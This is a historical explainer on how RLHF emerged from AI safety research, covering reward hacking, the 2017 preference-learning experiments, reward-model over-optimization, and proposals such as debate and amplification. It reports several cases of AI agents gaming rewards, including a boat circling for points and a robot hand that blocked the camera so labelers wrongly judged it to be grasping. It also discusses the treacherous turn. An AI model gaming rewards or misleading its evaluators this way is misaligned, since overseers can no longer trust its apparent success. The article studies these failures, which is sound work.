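# How reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an AI safety technique

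## The safety problem RLHF was meant to solve, and how the method works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare two or more outputs and choose the best one. A separate network learns to predict those choices by scoring outputs, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. Most people have encountered the results in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but the method predates them. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it from 2017 as a first step towards AI systems that do what people want, starting with simulated robots and Atari video games.

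### Rewards, policies and language models

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. Paul Christiano, who later led much of the early work on RLHF, defined it in an essay called *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*. A learner goes through a series of episodes, and in each one it interacts with an environment it does not know and eventually receives a numerical reward. Its goal is a high total reward. An episode might be one game of chess or one attempt by a robot to cross a room. The reward function is the rule that calculates the reward. The policy chooses the next action based on the current situation, and training changes it so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

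In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the phrase "the students opened their", an example from a McGill University lecture, it should rate "books" as a much more likely next word than "elephants". Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, which is called pretraining. A pretrained model continues text in whatever way the collection makes likely, which may not be what a user wants. Further training for a narrower purpose is called fine-tuning. RLHF is a form of fine-tuning in which the language model is the policy, an episode is usually the writing of one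 reply, and the reward depends on how good the reply is. No one knows how to write a program that calculates how good a reply is, and the same problem occurs in much simpler tasks.

### When the written reward is wrong

The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI had been training agents (systems that choose actions in an environment). Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). A human player understands that the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

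The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly, maximising the reward that OpenAI had given it. DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because learning from a single reward at the end is slow. Unless the extra rewards have a particular mathematical form, they can change which policy is best. In this case, they made circling earn more reward than racing.

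A circling boat in a game harms no one, as OpenAI acknowledged. The worry was about the general pattern, which Amodei and several co-authors had described that June in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper discusses accidents in machine learning without appealing to superintelligence. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the design process failed. The designer might write down the wrong objective. Or the designer might have a good way of judging results, such as asking a person, that is too expensive to use often. Or the objective might be right but the learning process itself might cause the harm, for example when a robot tries something dangerous to see what happens.

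The boat is an example of what the paper called reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the designer's intent. The paper classed this as a problem of wrong objectives. Its recurring example was an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make more of them. If the designer notices that a good day's cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This last case is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

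Amodei and colleagues thought that blaming these rewards on careless designers missed the common causes. An agent sees only part of its surroundings, so designers have to reward how things look to the agent. Complicated systems contain bugs, and a stronger agent has more ways of finding them. The obvious fixes also go wrong. To stop the cleaning robot from knocking over vases, a designer might penalise it for any change from the room's starting state. The robot would then also resist changes it did not cause, including those made by people in the office.

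Their argument was partly a forecast. Their examples were mostly hypothetical, and they conceded that designers of simple systems could usually spot a fault and correct it, but they expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Researchers are still working out when it appears. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reports that inducing the behaviour through reinforcement learning was harder than its researchers had expected, and that some families of models were much more likely than others to carry reward hacking over from one problem to the next. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticised the original paper's framing, comparing three of its problems with real deployments to look for aspects of the failures that such technical categories leave out.

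The important part of the 2016 paper for RLHF is its discussion of judgements that take a long time to make. The office's owner cares about something like how happy she would be with the cleaning if she spent a few hours examining it, but she cannot do that for every practice run. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. Among their suggestions was that a system should receive its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and train a model to predict it on the rest. They credited much of this discussion to an informal essay by one of the co-authors, published on the "AI control" blog where Christiano had been developing the same ideas.

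### Christiano's argument

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) set out a view he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to produce actions they rate highly. He contrasted this with trying to formally define what humans value, or properties such as low impact or corrigibility (roughly, a system's readiness to let people correct it). A person who can't write a formula for good cleaning can still look at two offices and point to the cleaner one. Similarly, OpenAI's own post remarked that a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the racing boat from going in circles.

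That account is Christiano's recollection, written eight years later in defense of his own work, but his earlier essays support it. *Approval directed agents* describes a machine called Arthur that, before each action, estimates how highly a man called Hugh would rate every option if he thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the option with the highest expected rating. *Concrete approval-directed agents* turned the idea into a procedure that Christiano believed a programmer could already implement, though he did not expect it to perform well with existing techniques. The system nearly always carries out its chosen action, but on a small, random share of occasions the procedure withholds the action and may send it to a human operator for a score. The system trains only on the scored cases, so it learns to choose as though a person were going to score each action.

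He chose reinforcement learning because it was the hard case. In the essay on episodic learning, he argued that any algorithm that performs well in the real world across many environments could probably perform well at reinforcement learning too. A safety method that did not work for reinforcement learning would therefore be of little use once powerful AI of any kind existed.

Christiano named two weaknesses from the start. One is that consequences are hard to evaluate. A system trained on ratings has an incentive to find whatever gets the highest rating, which may not be what is good. *Challenges for safe AI from RL* lists ways this can happen: an answer might exploit the rater's biases or misconceptions, or contain a threat, and a sufficiently capable system might break into the computer that records the scores. Christiano's main defence was to give the rater AI assistants, on the assumption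 that pointing out a trick is easier than carrying it out. This idea led towards amplification and debate, two later proposals in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone.

The other weakness is what safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system might behave well throughout training and then do something disastrous too quickly for anyone to detect or correct it. Ratings help little here because raters see no bad behaviour to mark down until that moment. In his essays, Christiano distinguishes attempts at deception, which another system might expose with a good rebuttal, from actions that leave no chance to repair the damage.

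He kept the approach despite both weaknesses. He thought it very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, and he observed that many of the proposed remedies share its basic structure of learning from expensive evaluations. If so, researchers would need to make the simple version work whatever they did next. The argument is good if the simple version can work at all, but most of his colleagues doubted that it could.

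Before 2017, as Christiano remembered it, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on human evaluations would take too much money and time to be practical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems, such as treacherous turns. *Efficient feedback* explains the difficulty with a question-answering system. If people write model answers, developers can store them and use them to train any number of systems. But a system trained only to imitate those answers gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the stored one, and no encouragement to admit ignorance where a person would have known the answer. Rating the system's own answers avoids these problems, but as the system changes, it gives new answers that need new ratings.

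In a modest hypothetical case, an agent takes ten million actions while learning a game, and a person needs two seconds to judge each one. Judging every action in that one training run would take more than 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

As a solution, the same essay proposes training an evaluator to predict the human ratings and letting it do most of the rating. Christiano called this very straightforward "in some sense" but suspected that getting it to work well would be challenging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reported the first serious test, in which people judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

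### The three steps

The policy first produces two outputs for the same situation, such as two short clips of a boat or two replies to one question. A labeler, a person paid for the work, chooses the better one. This choice is called a preference comparison, and a project collects many of them. Developers could ask for marks out of ten instead, but *Efficient feedback* gives a reason to prefer comparisons. As a system improves, an answer that once deserved a nine may deserve only a five, so someone would have to keep adjusting the scale, whereas labelers can go on choosing the better of two answers without any adjustment.

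Next, developers fit a reward model, the network that plays the part of Christiano's evaluator. It takes in one output and returns one number, r, and training adjusts its parameters until the numbers agree as well as possible with the labelers' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

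Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that a labeler will choose A 73 percent of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 percent.

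The loss measures how wrong a prediction was during training. For this formula, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 27 percent, the loss is about 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, and a less expected choice has a larger effect. When the labeler picks B, the push to narrow the gap between the scores is 0.73. When the labeler picks A, the push to widen it is 0.27. If 73 of every 100 labelers prefer A, the pushes balance when the gap is 1, and the model settles there.

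The formula handles disagreement among labelers by assuming that each output has one score on a single scale and that disagreement is random variation around that score. If half the labelers prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the reward model learns that length doesn't matter, even though it matters to both groups.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The policy can practise millions of times without a person watching, using a reward model trained on a few thousand human choices. With language models, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. This penalty grows as the policy moves away from the original model, which discourages strange text that happens to score well. Developers may then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat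 the process.

Repeating the process helps because a policy can hack a reward model like any other reward function. Amodei and colleagues had warned that a learned reward may be absurdly high for some inputs, and reinforcement learning is efficient at finding those inputs. If a policy is trained hard enough against a fixed reward model, its score keeps rising while the real quality of its output falls, which researchers call over-optimization. New comparisons let labelers mark down the tricks they can see, but Christiano's first weakness remains because they still miss the tricks they can't see.

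RLHF is harder to apply to language than to a boat race, where a labeler can tell racing from circling at a glance. A weak language model may produce two replies so poor that choosing between them provides little useful training data for the reward model, and a reward model built from a weak language model may not reliably score the better reply higher. That makes it plausible that RLHF needed large models, and two historical claims build on this idea. One is that researchers tried RLHF on small language models and it failed, and the other is that they built larger models in order to try it. Each claim needs checking separately, because an early attempt could have failed because of bad labels or immature methods rather than size, and a laboratory could have had many other reasons to want a bigger model.

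## The first systems: simulated robots and Atari games, up to 2018

The idea of training a machine on a person's judgements is older than the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people teach a program to play Tetris by sending a positive or negative signal after watching each piece land. The program turned these signals into numbers and used them to fit a model that predicted how much reward the trainer would give for any placement. It then chose the placement with the highest predicted reward.

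The program looked no further ahead than that. Knox and Stone explained why in a fuller account the next year, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). An attentive trainer has already considered where a move will lead, so the agent doesn't need to work out which of its earlier moves led to a later success.

Nine people trained the Tetris agent, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared it with programs that learned without a trainer. The fastest of these took 120 games to reach 50 lines, and the others played at random until at least game 100. But the agent soon stopped improving, while the best of the other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most trainers quit by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent any more.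 Knox and Stone suspected that the plateau was caused by their procedure for updating the reward model, or by the model itself, a weighted sum of 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column.

TAMER therefore already had a learned model of human reward, but it used scores instead of comparisons, and the agent never practised against the model to find strategies whose benefits come later. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. This kind of shift in scoring later led Christiano to prefer comparisons.

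Comparisons came from a separate line of work called preference-based reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two groups that introduced the approach independently in 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot uses the rankings to estimate how good a policy is, builds new candidates from the estimate, and demonstrates again. The method was tried on one robot in a maze and on two robots that interacted. The other group's paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng and colleagues, 2011), used a technique for learning rankings to improve a policy. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gave a formal framework, which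 it justified on the grounds that in many real tasks nobody has a numerical reward, or people make one up because the algorithm requires it.

Akrour's group gave the example of a swarm of robots in *APRIL* (2012). An expert can hardly write a reward function for the swarm or demonstrate what each robot should do, but she can often say which of two attempts went better. The same year, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used preferences between short stretches of behaviour, a way of collecting feedback that Christiano and colleagues later followed closely. Wilson's group simulated the preferences with their own statistical model rather than collecting them from people, so their experiments left open whether the method would work with human labelers.

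None of these systems used deep neural networks, partly because of when they were built. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues did not publish *Playing Atari with deep reinforcement learning* until 2013. Knox and Stone had mentioned neural networks as a possible reward model, but used linear models in their experiments. Akrour's group worked on small problems (the continuous ones had at most four degrees of freedom) and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen. No one knew how to choose such features for the raw screen of a video game.

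The other obstacle was human time. A deep network might need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game. In some earlier systems the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, so a trainer would have had to supervise all of that play. Christiano and colleagues said that scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning was new, and acknowledged that others had already learned a reward from people and optimised it. That seems a fair division of credit. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) extended TAMER to raw images with *Deep TAMER*, which came out in September, three months after the paper by Christiano and colleagues.

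### How the 2017 system worked

Christiano began working full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He recalled in 2023 that he had considered using synthetic feedback, in which a program stands in for the labeler, to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. His manager, Amodei, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. The team, which included Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind, ran both kinds of experiment.

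The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, the system takes two clips of the agent's recent behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and shows them side by side. The labeler picks one, calls a tie, or says the clips can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. Most labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they also had to play the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

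The reward model gives a number to each moment in a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the sum of these numbers as the clip's score. Because the model learns to score single moments, it can also score all the play that no one has looked at.

Christiano and colleagues refined the method by training an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels, and averaging their outputs after putting them on a common scale. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to send to labelers. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the labeler's choice, and sent out the pairs on which the predictions varied most, because a labeler's answer should be more useful where the models disagree. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

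They also assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. Labelers sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, but under the plain formula the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a 99.9 percent chance and the labeler chooses B. Under the plain formula, B's probability is 0.001 and the loss is about 6.9. With the allowance for random answers, B's probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.051, and the loss is about 3.0, so a single mistake affects the reward model much less.

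Labelling continued throughout training, at a falling rate. In the Atari runs, the labellers first judged 500 pairs from an untrained agent, then judged the rest as the agent improved. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that the agent's current behaviour carried enough weight.

The researchers also had to remove clues about the goal. Atari games display the score on the screen, so they covered the score with a black rectangle. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over. The agent could learn from this that falling matters, so they removed those endings. In the tests with synthetic labels, they replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn from comparisons.

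### Results on the robots and the games

Each task had a true reward function, hidden from the agent, that the researchers used to measure its progress. They compared training on human labels with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward and with training on synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. A gap between the human and synthetic results would suggest that the labels, rather than the learning method, were responsible.

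The eight robot tasks took place in a physics simulator and included running to the right and keeping a pendulum upright. Agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well on every task as agents trained on the true reward, although their progress was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success, as well as for success itself.

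Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as synthetic ones, except on a walking robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions for Ant told contractors to prioritise standing upright. The written reward included a similar bonus, but it helped less. The evidence from human labels is weaker because each result comes from a single training run, while each synthetic result averages five. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers also did the labelling.

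The Atari games were harder, and the team used 5,500 human labels for each of seven games. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with only 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents with synthetic labels eventually came near that level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a good deal but never reached it.

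Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues listed possible reasons, including labeling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and contractors working at uneven hours, which bunched the labels around a few stages of training. With human labels, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two from that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Q\*bert and Breakout.

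In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the game's true score. The game gives points for overtaking, and an agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the agent trained on the score had almost nothing to learn from. Labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which gave their agent enough feedback to start learning. Leike and colleagues described its eventual play as superhuman.

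Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People had to judge less than 1 percent of the agent's experience according to the June paper, and about 0.1 percent according to the version that Christiano and colleagues published at the NIPS conference. The Atari figure is closer to the first number, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55 percent. For these tasks, the human judgements that many researchers had thought too expensive cost about as much as the computing. Computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

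The networks were tiny. The reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units, and the one for Atari had well under a million parameters, going by its published layer sizes. RLHF itself therefore did not need large models. It worked with small networks that began with no knowledge, on tasks where a stranger could see within two seconds which clip was better. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei cautioned that the results were limited to very simple environments and suggested that feedback in language might let people communicate more in less time.

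### The backflip

The method was meant to teach behaviour for which nobody has a reward function, and matching a known score was only a check on it. The best-known demonstration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. One of the researchers answered about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and Hopper learned to flip backwards and land upright repeatedly. Meanwhile the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

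The OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. Their formula rewarded backward rotation, multiplied by a factor that grew with the robot's height and a few other quantities. Hopper did flip, but OpenAI judged the result much less elegant than the backflip learned from human feedback, and published videos of both for comparison.

The team taught two other new behaviours in the same way. With 800 comparisons, a robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent in Enduro learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. All three demonstrations are weaker evidence than the benchmark results because the researchers supplied the feedback themselves and had no true reward to measure against. They could only judge from the videos whether the agent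 had done what they wanted.

### Outdated labels and a deceptive robot hand

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. In the most revealing test, they collected all the labels at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. The labels were synthetic and always agreed with the true score, so careless labelers cannot have caused the failure.

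The problem arose because an untrained agent plays badly, so early clips contain only bad play, and a reward model that learns from them captures only part of what matters in the game. Later the agent reaches situations that no one has judged. As Leike and colleagues explained, the reward model's scores for these situations are guesses, and the agent exploits any that are too high. If people keep labelling clips, they see the endless rally and can mark it down.

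Other tests partly supported using comparisons instead of scores. On the robots, a model trained to predict which clip was better worked much better than one trained to predict each clip's total reward. On Atari, neither model was consistently better. Comparisons between single frames of the robots were much less useful than comparisons between clips. People needed a moment to understand any scene, however short, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip that made that effort worthwhile.

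OpenAI also described a failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that the hand seemed to be holding the object when a person watched the video. The labellers mistakenly approved, and the reward model predicted their choices correctly, so more labels of the same kind would have reinforced the behaviour. Training favoured whatever the labellers preferred, so the behaviour did not require any intention to deceive.

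OpenAI dealt with the trick by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. This was a very simple case of the first weakness Christiano had named, that consequences are hard to evaluate. The fix worked because someone had noticed the trick. OpenAI described the case in a short paragraph and did not report how often such things happened.

### Adding demonstrations

Several of the same researchers took up two other limits of the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that an agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and a player has to explore to find them, two clips of random play will almost always both show nothing of interest. Comparisons also provide little information, at most the equivalent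 of a few hundred yes-or-no answers per hour of a person's time.

To solve this, Ibarz and colleagues had an expert game tester record between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent began by imitating these recordings and kept them in its memory for the rest of its training, while the system learned a reward model from comparisons as before. In some runs the system also created labels automatically by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than any early clip of the agent. Ibarz and colleagues dropped two of the 2017 refinements, the ensemble and the search for pairs on which its predictions differed, because choosing pairs at random worked just as well.

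The table gives average scores for the expert and for two kinds of agent, both of which had the expert's recordings. One kind was trained on a reward learned from 6,800 synthetic labels and the automatic labels, and the other on the game's real score.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
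| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did better than those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games, sometimes far worse. Ibarz and colleagues called this comparison unfair to their method because the agents in the last column received the true reward at every step, while theirs received feedback on less than 1 percent of steps. They claimed superhuman play on Pong and Enduro.

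Demonstrations mattered most where exploration was hard. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Enduro, however, the expert was not very good, and the agent did better without demonstrations.

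Adding comparisons to imitation improved the agent's performance in every game except Private Eye, according to the results section, or in seven of the nine games, according to the abstract. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent much worse unless the system also used the automatic labels.

The Seaquest result shows that comparisons record which clip was better, but not by how much. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface. Because the end of the game was hidden, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent could make up for it by using the extra time to shoot. Bringing divers to the surface scores far more than shooting, but a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference in size only if it happens to see other pairs with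 rewards in between.

The results also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm from the 2017 team's. Without demonstrations, their agents scored about 1,600 on Enduro, where the earlier method had scored zero. On Beamrider, they scored 3,000 with more labels than the earlier method used to reach 10,000. A poor RLHF result on one task could therefore come from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than the human feedback.

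Most of these runs used synthetic labels. When contractors supplied the labels instead, results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers, but when the researchers added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, results got much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors' attempts to be helpful caused a larger problem. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes no points away for that, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball. The agent then sometimes let the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

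The same kind of help from labelers had improved the results in the 2017 experiments on Ant and Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues found that it could also create what they called "reward pits", in which an agent keeps repeating a fruitless action that a labeler once saw as a promising start.

Their last experiment tested whether a finished reward model could train a new agent without further labelling. They froze reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the first step, but they did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, which is over-optimization. The original agents had not exploited the same faults in the reward models because labelling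 had continued while they trained.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although scores sometimes dipped temporarily in ordinary runs too. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop was an effective way to prevent reward hacking in Atari games. Their results are good evidence about hacking caused by outdated labels. They are weaker evidence about cases like the robot hand, because synthetic labels based on the true score don't depend on how the behavior looks.

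## First attempts with language models, 2017 to 2018

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind eventually wanted to train AI systems on human judgements about whether a piece of advice is honest or a decision is fair. Labelers cannot make such judgements by watching video clips, the way they can judge two seconds of Pong. The researchers tried RLHF on a language model in 2017, with discouraging results. In 2018 they published three proposals for going beyond RLHF, all of which work best with AI systems that can explain themselves in words.

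### Why they wanted language

Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, had more conviction about language than Christiano did, by Christiano's account. He led a group called the Reflection Team, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking (2024). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he argued that natural language was the most important domain because people use it to talk about abstract concepts and subtle moral ones. A month later, Irving's slides *Safety at OpenAI* (2019) listed "moral", "honest" and "corrigible" among the qualities that researchers wanted in an AI system but could not define formally. Like Christiano, he wanted to learn them by asking people questions, and tasks such as making a simulated robot run to the right left little room for questions about honesty or morality.

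Language might also improve the human judgements. Irving mentioned an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the names, and those with white-sounding names got more calls back than those with black-sounding names. An AI system that could write to the person judging the résumés might warn them about this bias and suggest that they look at education or experience instead.

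*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), from DeepMind, gave more technical reasons for working with language. Users could give feedback much more efficiently in words, and a reward model that represented situations in language might cope better with new ones. Existing prose also contains a lot of information about human intentions, which a system might pick up through pretraining. If it had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, people might need to give far less feedback to explain what they wanted. This was speculation, but it is an early form of the argument that a more capable model could be easier to align. But Leike and colleagues also warned that a stronger agent is more likely to surprise its designers.

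### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling

Irving's slides included a graph illustrating Christiano's old worry that people cannot always judge consequences. Once an AI system is stronger than a human, the reward that a person predicts for its behaviour diverges from the actual reward. Irving proposed having AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, and he listed three closely related ways to do it.

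Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of all the facts about both places, and relies on each side to raise its strongest point. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues said only experiments could settle whether it is.

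They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory different problems require. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks, and let q be the question. If one system offers an answer x and the judge checks it unaided, the method can solve problems of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

If an opponent may then make any reply y, the winning answer has to survive all of them:

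there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every", which widens the range of problems the judge can settle. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can't count them but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks it. The argument assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues presented it only as an analogy.

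Irving and colleagues' one machine-learning experiment on debate used no language. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent, or to only 74.4 percent when the second player did not have to commit to one digit. The players were search programs that could test thousands of possible moves against the judge, so the experiment tested the rules of the game, not whether a trained system can argue. Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate in natural language as soon as possible, but wrote that dialogue models "remain far from human performance".

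In amplification, a person who can't answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI system, and combines their answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave the example of finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, which no single copy would need to read in full. The system then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it slightly more helpful in the next round. Christiano explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that by the end of training, several copies of the system would do most of the overseeing and the person would do very little.

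The process starts slowly because an untrained system gives "incoherent or useless" answers. At first the person can answer only questions that need no help, and the system learns to copy those answers. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five mathematical puzzles. One was to work out where a number ends up after repeating the same shuffle of 64 numbers many times. A natural way to split a question about eight shuffles is to ask where the number is after four, and then where four more would take it. The system learned the puzzles nearly as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a program written for each puzzle did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this left open whether people could split up interesting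 real questions. They also said that imitating a person on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model.

Recursive reward modeling, the proposal by Leike and colleagues, repeats RLHF on increasingly difficult tasks. Developers first train a system on tasks that people can judge unaided. That system then helps people judge the next system, which does harder tasks. For example, if developers used ordinary RLHF to train a system to write fantasy novels, labelers would have to read whole novels. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Developers could train each assistant by RLHF because those jobs are easier to judge. Leike and colleagues did not know whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next system. If the assistants overlooked some aspect of the novel, the system writing it might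 change that aspect in any direction without losing reward. They offered the proposal as a direction for research and did not claim it would succeed.

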